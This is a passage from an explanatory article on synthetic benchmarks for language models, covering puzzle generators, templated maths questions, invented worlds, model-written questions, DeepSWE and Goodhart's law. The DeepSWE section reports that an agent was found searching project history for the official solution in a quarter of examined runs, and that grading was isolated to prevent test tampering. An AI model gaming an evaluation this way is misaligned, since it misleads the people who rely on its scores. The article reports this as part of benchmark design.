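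According to the abstract of the conference version of *BeyondBench*, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.8% lower without tools, and that of the small GPT-5-nano was 44.0% lower. Srivastava and colleagues point out that models with scores above 90% on older fixed benchmarks, such as the school mathematics test GSM8K, got only about 50% on their generated problems. They take this as a sign that the older scores exaggerate reasoning ability. But their comparison uses the hard puzzles, which are much more difficult than school mathematics, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from memorised questions.

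An average over a set of puzzles also hides how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the puzzles get larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model makes each move correctly with the same probability, p, and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of solving the puzzle is p raised to the power of 2ⁿ − 1.

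| Discs | Moves | Solved with a 1% error rate per move | Solved with a 0.1% error rate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |

A test with three discs would make the two models look almost equal, and one with eight discs would make the first look incompetent. The full curve shows that in both cases the second model makes a tenth as many errors per move. A steady error rate can produce a steep drop, which is also a reason to be careful about claims that a model's reasoning "collapses" at a certain size.

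The actual drops in BeyondBench were even steeper. Most open models did well with three to five discs and failed completely with six or more. A model that solves 90% of five-disc puzzles should solve about 81% of six-disc ones if its error rate per move stays the same, so something else must go wrong. The models probably didn't run out of space for the answer, because the test leaves out problems whose solutions would be too long, and even eight discs need only about 3,060 tokens, not counting the model's reasoning. In Sudoku, accuracy fell from 80–90% on 4×4 grids to below 10% on 9×9 grids. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the models have no reliable way to keep track of a puzzle's state and go back after a mistake.

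Larger puzzles were sometimes easier. GPT-OSS's accuracy on cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words may give the solver more information.

A score can also depend on how much reasoning a model does before answering. *A2RBench* (2026) introduced automatically generated reasoning tasks with formally checkable answers. On a subset of 108 tasks, GPT-5 scored 38.0% and used an average of about 3,175 tokens per task. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 23.1% and used 989. The gap may be mostly due to the amount of reasoning, though GPT-5.2 scored 17.6% with almost the same number of tokens as GPT-5.4.

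The size of a puzzle is a rough guide to its difficulty, and researchers have looked for a better one since long before language models. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, devised the C-tests, which consist of letter series to continue. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g, because two series alternate and one of them runs backwards through the alphabet. He calculated the difficulty of a series x from the programs p that can print it:

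Kt(x) = min over p of [ length of p in bits + log₂(number of steps p takes) ]

A series is easy if a short, fast program can produce it. He also left out series with a second explanation about as simple as the first, since test-takers could reasonably give a different answer. People did worse on items with a higher calculated difficulty. This difficulty can be calculated before anyone takes the test and doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas the difficulty of an exam question is known only after people have tried it. However, calculating it is practical only for very simple patterns.

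### Changing the details of a known question

A template turns one question into many by replacing its names and numbers with variables. Suppose a problem says that Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 9, and needs to know how many are left. In the template, a person with any name buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z, so the answer is xy − z, and z can't exceed xy because the number of pencils left can't be negative. Every version requires the same steps, so a model that can carry out those steps should do equally well on the new questions as on the original.

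In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether models had learned to reason or had just seen similar questions. They wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions, generated 50 versions of each, and gave them to 25 models, treating them as 50 separate tests of 100 questions. A model's scores varied across the tests more than one might expect. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't.

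Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions were in the training data. They also hypothesised that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

The drop from old to new questions is weak evidence for this. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of four points, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones.

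Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found such a difference. The new versions tend to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. The reanalysis covered 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, and the size of the numbers accounted for half of these cases. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of four rewritten prompts. With only 100 templates, a small real drop could still go unnoticed, and Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant sentences, which had caused the largest drops.

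Stronger models are less sensitive to such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models performed well under most changes in format and wording. Irrelevant information caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

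*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports lower scores on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K for every model in its preliminary test, and *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports the same for three small open models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that small reasoning models trained on larger models' answers still gave very uneven results across versions of one simple problem.

Scores fall further on variants of harder problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) applies templates to problems from mathematics competitions. DeepSeek-R1 and another leading model of the time lost less than 5% of their scores on an easier competition, but the strongest systems lost up to 28.1% on variants of the AIME. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves several versions of it. A model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all five of five versions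 right only 77% of the time.

### Invented worlds

A template can't separate reasoning from knowledge if the question is about real things. A model that gives Mozart's date of birth may have worked it out from a document in the prompt or remembered it from training. The date in the document is hard to change consistently because other articles mention people who met him. Some designers therefore invent all the facts.

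Researchers at Facebook released the bAbI tasks in 2015. A program simulated a very simple world in which people walked between rooms and picked up objects. It printed each action as a sentence and then generated questions, such as where the milk was at the end. Each of the 20 tasks tested a different skill, such as counting or combining two facts. By the end of 2016, a neural network trained on 10,000 examples per task could pass all 20, but this gave it little ability to understand ordinary text.

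*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a much larger world for each evaluation. The program makes family trees, then adds random friendships and gives each person a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It turns these facts into short encyclopedia articles using fixed sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

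The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller parts. One rule replaces a person's name with a phrase such as "the friend of David", and the program can apply it repeatedly to produce questions like "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" For every question, the program also writes a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, to find all the correct answers in the list of facts. The articles mention only close relatives, such as siblings and sons, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five.

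Each person has one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies, so these alone allow over 10²⁶² possible worlds of 50 people. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the questions resist contamination in practice, leaving that to later work.

They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 500 questions per world. In the three main setups, the model was given all the articles in the prompt, was given four articles selected by a search system, or searched for articles itself as an agent. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when the model leaves out correct names or adds wrong ones. In the first two columns, the prompt also included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

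| Model and number of people | All articles in the prompt | Four selected articles | Searching as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o, 500 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, 5,000 | too long | 7.0 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, 50 | 52.4 | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, 500 | 19.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored almost the same with 50 people and all the articles in the prompt, but DeepSeek-R1-32B did much worse when the prompt got longer. It was also poor at using the search tools. GPT-4o's score fell very little in a larger world when it used those tools to find the articles.

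The number of reasoning steps had a separate effect. Models that had all the articles in the prompt, or that searched as agents, scored nearly perfectly on the easiest questions and did worse as the number of steps rose. Selecting four articles in advance failed almost completely on questions with five or more steps, because the model had to read earlier articles to find out which later ones it needed. A single average would have hidden the differences between these problems. These models are now old, so the way the test separates the causes of failure is more useful than the scores.

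### Questions written by a language model

Puzzles and family trees cover few of the subjects that people care about, and no solver can check an answer in corporate finance. A language model can write questions on almost any subject, but it can get the answers wrong.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, reduce this risk by starting with the solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a textbook chapter and writes a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter. It then writes a multiple-choice question that those steps answer. Claude Opus 4.6 checks every step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and sends faulty questions back for repair. The system produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance from five textbooks for $515, or about 28 cents each.

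Checking the questions by hand took far more effort. Two experts spent 118 hours on a sample, about 24 minutes per question. In the random samples, they found errors in the answer key for 3 of 100 questions on machine learning, 0 of 80 on corporate finance and 0 of 22 on personal finance. Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The personal finance sample is too small to show much, since even with a true error rate of 13%, about one sample in 20 of that size would contain no errors. The experts also checked 88 questions that at least one of the two strongest models had got wrong, where errors in the answer key are more likely, and found only two.

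The questions were not easy, even for the models that made them. The best model answered about 72% of questions correctly in machine learning and 50% in personal finance. But the models that wrote and checked the questions were also among the 12 tested, and it is unclear whether this helped them. The method may also exclude the hardest material, because the checking model can only approve solutions it can follow.

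### Questions and tasks written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a synthetic test because specialists wrote its questions to be difficult for machines, though it looks like an exam for people. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* describes the process. About 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for a share of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best questions. The organisers first gave every question to leading AI models and kept only those that the models got wrong. Experts then reviewed these, and 2,500 questions made it into the benchmark.

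These organisers kept the questions that their models failed, whereas exam boards keep questions that separate stronger students from weaker ones. Low scores on the first release were therefore partly a result of the selection and were weak evidence of how models would do on typical academic questions.

Selecting questions this way also concentrates mistakes. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers later have to find the faulty questions, which is difficult when few people know the subject.

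According to the critique, the benchmark may not test what users need. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and the prizes may have encouraged contributors to write obscure or tricky questions. The benchmark also leaves out communication and work on unclear problems. But models' scores on it still differ widely, while their scores on MMLU no longer do.

Experts can set longer tasks in software without marking the results by hand, because a program can test whether the code works. Many coding benchmarks use past changes to public projects, such as bug fixes, and the tests that came with them. SWE-bench Verified was the best known of these until OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced that the company would stop using it because of flawed tests and contamination. Tests written for one fix can reject a correct solution, for example because it lacks a helper function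 with the expected name.

The data company Datacurve built DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 tasks, to avoid both problems. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says the tasks are original, cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, and have never become part of those projects. A hand-written grader tests what the finished software does and ignores how the code is organised. AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi, adds that the task writers often maintain the projects they write about, so they know what a realistic request looks like. The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in the rival SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions are about five times as long, at 668 lines.

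The agent works in an isolated computer environment without internet access. In version 1.1, it saves its changes at the end, and the system copies only these changes to a clean environment for grading. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that this stops an agent from passing by tampering with the testing software. The new version also deletes later changes from the project's history, where an agent might look for the official solution. According to Shi, Claude Opus 4.6 had tried this in 25% of the runs his team examined, including runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

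In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 67%, Claude Opus 4.8 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists later results, including 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra on Datacurve's leaderboard in September and 79.0% for Muse Wonder Full in October. Meta reported the 79.0% for its own model, possibly with a different set-up. The differences at the top are small for a test of 113 tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives a score of 70% a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the leaderboard's margins cover only the variation between runs.

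Results from many models can do for a benchmark part of what student data does for an exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page analyses 36,289 results from 68 systems. It gives each system one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and predicts success from the difference. On results not used to calculate the scores, the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the tasks have a fairly consistent order of difficulty for machines, although it doesn't show that they measure software engineering.

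In an outside check of the first version, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each task's official solution through that task's grader. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a program. Four still failed after Kim fixed this, for reasons that could include a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in other software. Version 1.1 fixed some problems of this kind two weeks later. The benchmark also contains few tasks that consist of finding a bug or reorganising existing code, which take up much of a programmer's time, so its scores may not predict how well a model does ordinary programming work. Because Datacurve has published the tasks and solutions, later models may have trained on them.

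For most office work, no program can judge the result. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI published only 220 of them. The tasks barely fit the definition of synthetic, because the professionals based them on work they had done in their jobs, but the instructions and files were new. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the cases. Such grading can take account of style and judgement, but experts must spend many more hours grading each new model.

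## How well synthetic scores predict other performance

The main objection to synthetic tests is that a task can be new, free of contamination and perfectly graded, and still have nothing to do with what people use models for. Few people need a model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example. Designers usually reply by showing that their test correlates with a better-known benchmark. The correlation is evidence that the two tests rank models similarly, but it doesn't show that the synthetic test predicts how well a model will do at someone's job or measures the ability it is named after.

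### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose 15 models come from five generations of three models each, and every generation is better at everything than the one before. Within a generation, the models differ in how well they handle negation, meaning words such as "not" and "except". Someone writes a negation test that mostly depends on vocabulary, and it happens to put the three models of each generation in exactly the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when they are opposite, compares the test with the models' true ability at negation:

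ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In each generation the best and worst models swap places, so the differences are 2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 8. Over five generations the total is 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/3,360 = 0.93. The correlation is high, but the test reverses the order of every pair of models from the same generation, which are the ones a buyer usually has to choose between.

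Researchers can check for this by holding general quality constant. Suppose a test correlates at 0.90 with the ability it is meant to measure, and both correlate at 0.95 with the models' average score on other benchmarks. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of that average, is (0.90 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²), or about −0.03. The test then adds almost no information about the ability beyond what the average provides. Such strong correlations with general quality are plausible because scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated.

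### S3Eval and BIG-Bench Hard

*S3Eval* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on random database tables. A program fills a table with random strings, numbers and dates, then writes a random query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One query selects the smallest number in a column called "skeptic". The model has to give the result without running the query. The main experiments used tables with 15 rows and 8 columns, and 1,000 queries in each of three runs.

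The researchers compared the scores with BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this benchmark consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its creators selected them. Across 15 models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.953. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.90, which means that the two tests put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. For ten models specialised in code, the Pearson correlation with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was 0.967.

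But the 15 models varied widely in ability. StableLM-7B scored 4.2% on S3Eval and 24.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, while ChatGPT scored 47.2% and 70.1%. Among the eight models that scored between 18% and 35% on S3Eval, the correlation falls to about 0.65, calculated from the scores Lei and colleagues published. XGen-7B scored higher than Qwen-7B on S3Eval (24.6% to 19.4%) but lower on BIG-Bench Hard (34.5% to 45.2%). Correlations nearly always fall when the range is narrower, and with only eight models, 0.65 is a rough figure. The ten code models came from just three families, each in several sizes, so their correlation is partly due to larger models being better.

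The result still has some value, because not every artificial task would have produced it. Lei and colleagues also tried a simple lookup task, in which the model finds the value for a given key, and it had a low correlation with BIG-Bench Hard. But it is generous of them to call BIG-Bench Hard realistic. Its tasks include evaluating Boolean expressions and tracking shuffled objects, so much of the agreement is between two sets of artificial tasks.

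A correlation may also stop holding once developers train on the task. Lei and colleagues trained a small code model, StarCoder-1B, on a million generated examples. It did much worse on new tables and new kinds of query than on the tables it had trained on. They conclude that new query templates can still reveal a model's real ability. But the original correlation came from models without such training and doesn't apply to models with it.

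### Questions generated from documents

A synthetic test can also cover the material that a particular user cares about. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) tests whether questions that language models write from documents rank models in the same way as human-written questions. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets of short passages with human-written questions. Thirteen models wrote new questions about the same passages, and the researchers compared the models' scores on the new questions and the human ones.

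The table gives results for some of the question writers. The rank correlations compare models by their average score across all datasets. The accuracy correlation treats each model's score on each dataset as a separate point, which is a harder test.

| Question writer | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
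| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Which model writes the questions matters a great deal, and a generally strong model isn't always good at it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that nearly every model got almost all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings depend on the question format, but this is hard to accept given the table, where the rank correlation for the combined set is 0.91 with multiple-choice questions and 0.61 with open-ended ones.

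Llama 4 Maverick, the best writer of multiple-choice questions, had also reworded most of the human questions and added wrong answer options to them. This could have made the two sets more alike, but it is less of a concern because Majurski and Matuszek report almost the same results when other models did the rewording.

Majurski and Matuszek also tried to reproduce six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by generating questions from free textbooks. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation 0.78, although they hadn't matched the topics. Of 120 questions they checked by hand, 111 were entirely correct. A test with errors in about 7.5% of its questions can't separate models that get nearly everything right, and they say the method isn't yet suitable for the very best models. It could help a company choose between cheaper models for answering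 questions about its own manuals. But the study compared generated questions only with other test questions, so the company would still have to check that the higher-scoring model is more useful to its staff.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, examined whether a model can replace the people who write a demanding reading test. They chose two benchmarks written by crowdworkers. DROP requires counting, arithmetic or comparison of facts in a passage. CondaQA tests negation, and its design partly isolates that ability. Each CondaQA question comes with a bundle of four versions of a passage: the original, one that words the negation differently, one that changes what is negated, and one that removes the negation. In one example, a man loses nearly everything he owns except a guitar and a car, and the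 question is whether he could play the guitar afterwards. In the edited version, he loses the guitar too. A model gets credit for a bundle only if it answers correctly for all four versions, so it can't succeed by giving the answer that usually fits the topic.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits for the same kind of Wikipedia passages after many rounds of work on its instructions. Sixteen language researchers then judged whether samples of human and generated items followed the benchmarks' writing guidelines, which Gill and colleagues call validity. The judges accepted generated items more often than human ones in four of the six categories, including CondaQA questions (64.5% versus 58.1%).

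To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them considered valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. They then tested five models on both versions. The CondaQA columns show the percentage of bundles that each model got entirely right, and the DROP columns show F1 scores.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
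|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated DROP questions were easier for every model, by 17 to 24 points. Gill and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions, which broke the writing into small steps, may have made the questions both valid and easy. A test this easy would saturate sooner, even if someone checked its answers carefully.

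They also conclude that generated tests can't replace human ones even for ranking models, because Llama 3.3 ranked first on the human version of CondaQA and last on the generated one. The evidence for this is weaker. The percentages fit sets of only 43 and 44 bundles, so Llama's lead over o3-mini on the human version would be four bundles. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions. The study also used one model, from 2024, to write the questions, and a newer one might write harder ones.

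### Coding benchmarks and a team's own work

None of these three studies measured how models perform in actual use, which is much harder because someone has to record what happens when people give models real work. Of the studies described so far, the comparison of MedQA with hospital records came closest.

Software teams can at least check whether a benchmark's tasks look like theirs. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, analysed 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks, along with 14,922 runs by six agents. They described each task's reference solution in three ways:

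- Spread is how widely the change is distributed over a project's files and directories.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines, so a change that only adds code scores 1.
- Centrality combines how many other parts of the project are connected to the changed code, how often developers have recently changed those files, and how complex the code is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed in at least two of these. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed in all three, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes. The benchmarks for new features differed partly because their creators built them in different ways. In FeatureBench, at least 100 lines of working code are removed from a project and the agent has to restore the lost functionality, so the reference solutions consist almost entirely of additions. FeatBench includes only changes to existing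 functions, which probably makes it more relevant to a team that maintains old software. Also, only some benchmarks give the agent the names and inputs of the functions it has to write.

These differences matter for scores because all six agents tended to solve tasks with less widely spread changes and less central code. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 for the individual measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half the tasks came from one benchmark, which makes the pooled results less general.

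Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that teams calculate the same profile for changes they have already completed, and use it to choose public tasks or find gaps that their own tasks could fill. They caution that a similar profile doesn't predict success on a team's work. Passing a benchmark's tests also doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code. To find out how an agent will do, a team should therefore try it on some of its own past tasks and have developers review the results. This is necessary even when a benchmark is built from real work, since the five benchmarks represent such different kinds of work.

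### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a study of puzzles that received a lot of attention in the press. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The study used four puzzles that a program could make larger step by step:

- the Tower of Hanoi, with its stack of discs;
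- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the two main models. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones, which the researchers called a "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models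 had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. The most serious problem was in River Crossing, where the Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. That puzzle has no solution, but the grader counted every attempt at it as a failure.

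Lawsen's other main argument was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 discs about 82,000, which is over the token limit. But most models had failed before nine discs, so the limit can't explain the collapse. An earlier version of the reply put the largest puzzle that would fit at about seven discs, because it assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this and argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

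Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct, but there were too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook example, so a model could write it from memory and still be unable to carry out the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that models typically made their first mistake in the eight-disc puzzle at around move 40 of 255, long before running out of space. As in BeyondBench, a constant error rate per move doesn't explain the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disc puzzles.

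Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so no single answer would be long. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved the same discs back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

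The River Crossing results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the solvable puzzles even with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, while the models in Apple's study mostly failed with three or more pairs. This weakens the Apple team's claim that reasoning models in general can't handle such constraints. The Tower of Hanoi result is better supported, since two teams found failures at about the same puzzle size with different models and methods.

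The newest published results on these puzzles appear to come from models released in 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. A model that can run code also only needs to write the short program that Lawsen asked for. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to see whether a model could carry out a long procedure itself. That is a reasonable way to isolate an ability, but it makes more sense to allow the tools people would give a model when predicting how useful it will be.

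### Checking a generator before reading its curve

A solver would have found the impossible crossings before any model attempted them. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. A computer can search all of them in a fraction of a second.

The prompt and the grader should also use the same criterion for success. Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World prompt required the fewest possible moves, but the grader accepted any valid solution. A program can easily find a good solution, but finding the shortest one can take enormously longer, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a much harder problem than the one being scored. Recording why each attempt failed also helps, because an illegal move, an abandoned answer and an answer that hit the token limit have different causes.

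The size of a puzzle can be a poor measure of its difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings of the same simple kind. With a boat for three, this method doesn't work, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that four and five pairs were the hardest settings. A graph of the model's results by number of pairs would show it failing and then succeeding again, although the model hadn't changed.

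The number of attempts also limits what a curve can show. A model that solves 10% of puzzles at some size will fail all 25 of 25 attempts about 7% of the time, and all ten of ten about 35% of the time. A score of zero after ten attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve puzzles of that size. Generating a few hundred more puzzles takes almost no computation, but running the model on them still costs money.

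## Why a fixed test comes to be targeted

A benchmark can lose value after its release even if all its items and answers are correct. Developers learn what is in it, a high score helps them sell their models, and some ways of raising the score don't make a model better at anything else. Economists noticed a similar problem with government statistics in the 1970s, and people now call it Goodhart's law.

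### Where the law comes from

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation in British data between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. Once the limits ended, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest, the money supply grew far faster than the relation implied, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Other countries had similar trouble, and the relation nearly always failed most clearly for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

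Goodhart described the pattern in *Problems of Monetary Management*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists among its July 1975 conference papers. In what he later called a jocular footnote, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one of her examples, about exam results, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes between them. Her version is easier to remember, but taken literally it is too strong, because a measure can get worse and still be useful. How much worse it gets depends on what the score reflects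 besides ability.

### Luck and familiarity in a high score

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. In the simplest, which they call regressional, selecting for a high score selects for everything that raises the score, including luck. If a developer trains 20 equally able versions of a model, and luck moves each version's score up or down by about two points, then even without any wrongdoing the highest score will on average be 3.7 points above that version's true level.

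To see how this works in general, write a model's score as

S = A + G

where A is its ability and G is its test-specific gain, meaning anything that raises the score on this test but not the ability. Familiarity with the question format, memory of the answers and luck all belong in G. Suppose that both vary across models according to independent normal distributions with a mean of 0, and that A has a variance of 1 and G a variance of v. The expected ability of a model with score s is then

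E[A | S = s] = s × Cov(A, S) / Var(S) = s / (1 + v)

because Cov(A, S) is just the variance of A. The last column below gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher score is also the more able one.

| Variance of test-specific gain | Expected ability at a score of 2 | Correlation between score and ability | Higher scorer is more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 85% |
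| 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 65% |

A high score mostly reflects ability when the variance is 0.25, but mostly reflects other factors when the variance is 4. Even then, choosing the higher-scoring of two models is better than choosing at random.

Targeting can also raise the average of G. If developers gain m points from it on average, the expected ability is (s − m)/(1 + v). A rise in m alone makes all scores too high but leaves the models in the same order. A rise in v, which happens when some developers target a test much more than others, makes the order less reliable. So v matters to a buyer choosing between two models, while both m and v matter to a regulator checking whether a model has passed some threshold.

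*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes the regressional form as probably the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Dividing a score by 1 + v makes this correction. If v is the same for all the models, the correction doesn't change their order. But if one developer's models have a v of 0.25 and another's have a v of 4, a score of 2 from the first implies an ability of 1.6, while a score of 2.5 from the second implies only 0.5. The buyer should then choose the model with the lower score. However, the buyer can't work out v from the scores on a single test, and a developer has little reason to publish it.

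In this model a higher score is always a good sign, if only a slight one, but this result depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure further is useless, and strong if it does harm. Harm is more likely when the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are less rare than in a normal one.

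A rare but large gain can have this effect, as when an answer key leaks. Suppose 99% of models have no test-specific gain and 1% have trained on the key, which adds 5 points. Expected ability is then 2.0 at a score of 2 and about 2.5 at a score of 3, but falls to −0.7 at a score of 4. Hardly any model is good enough to score 4 without the key, so most models with that score are slightly below average and have trained on it.

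### Three other ways for a measure to fail

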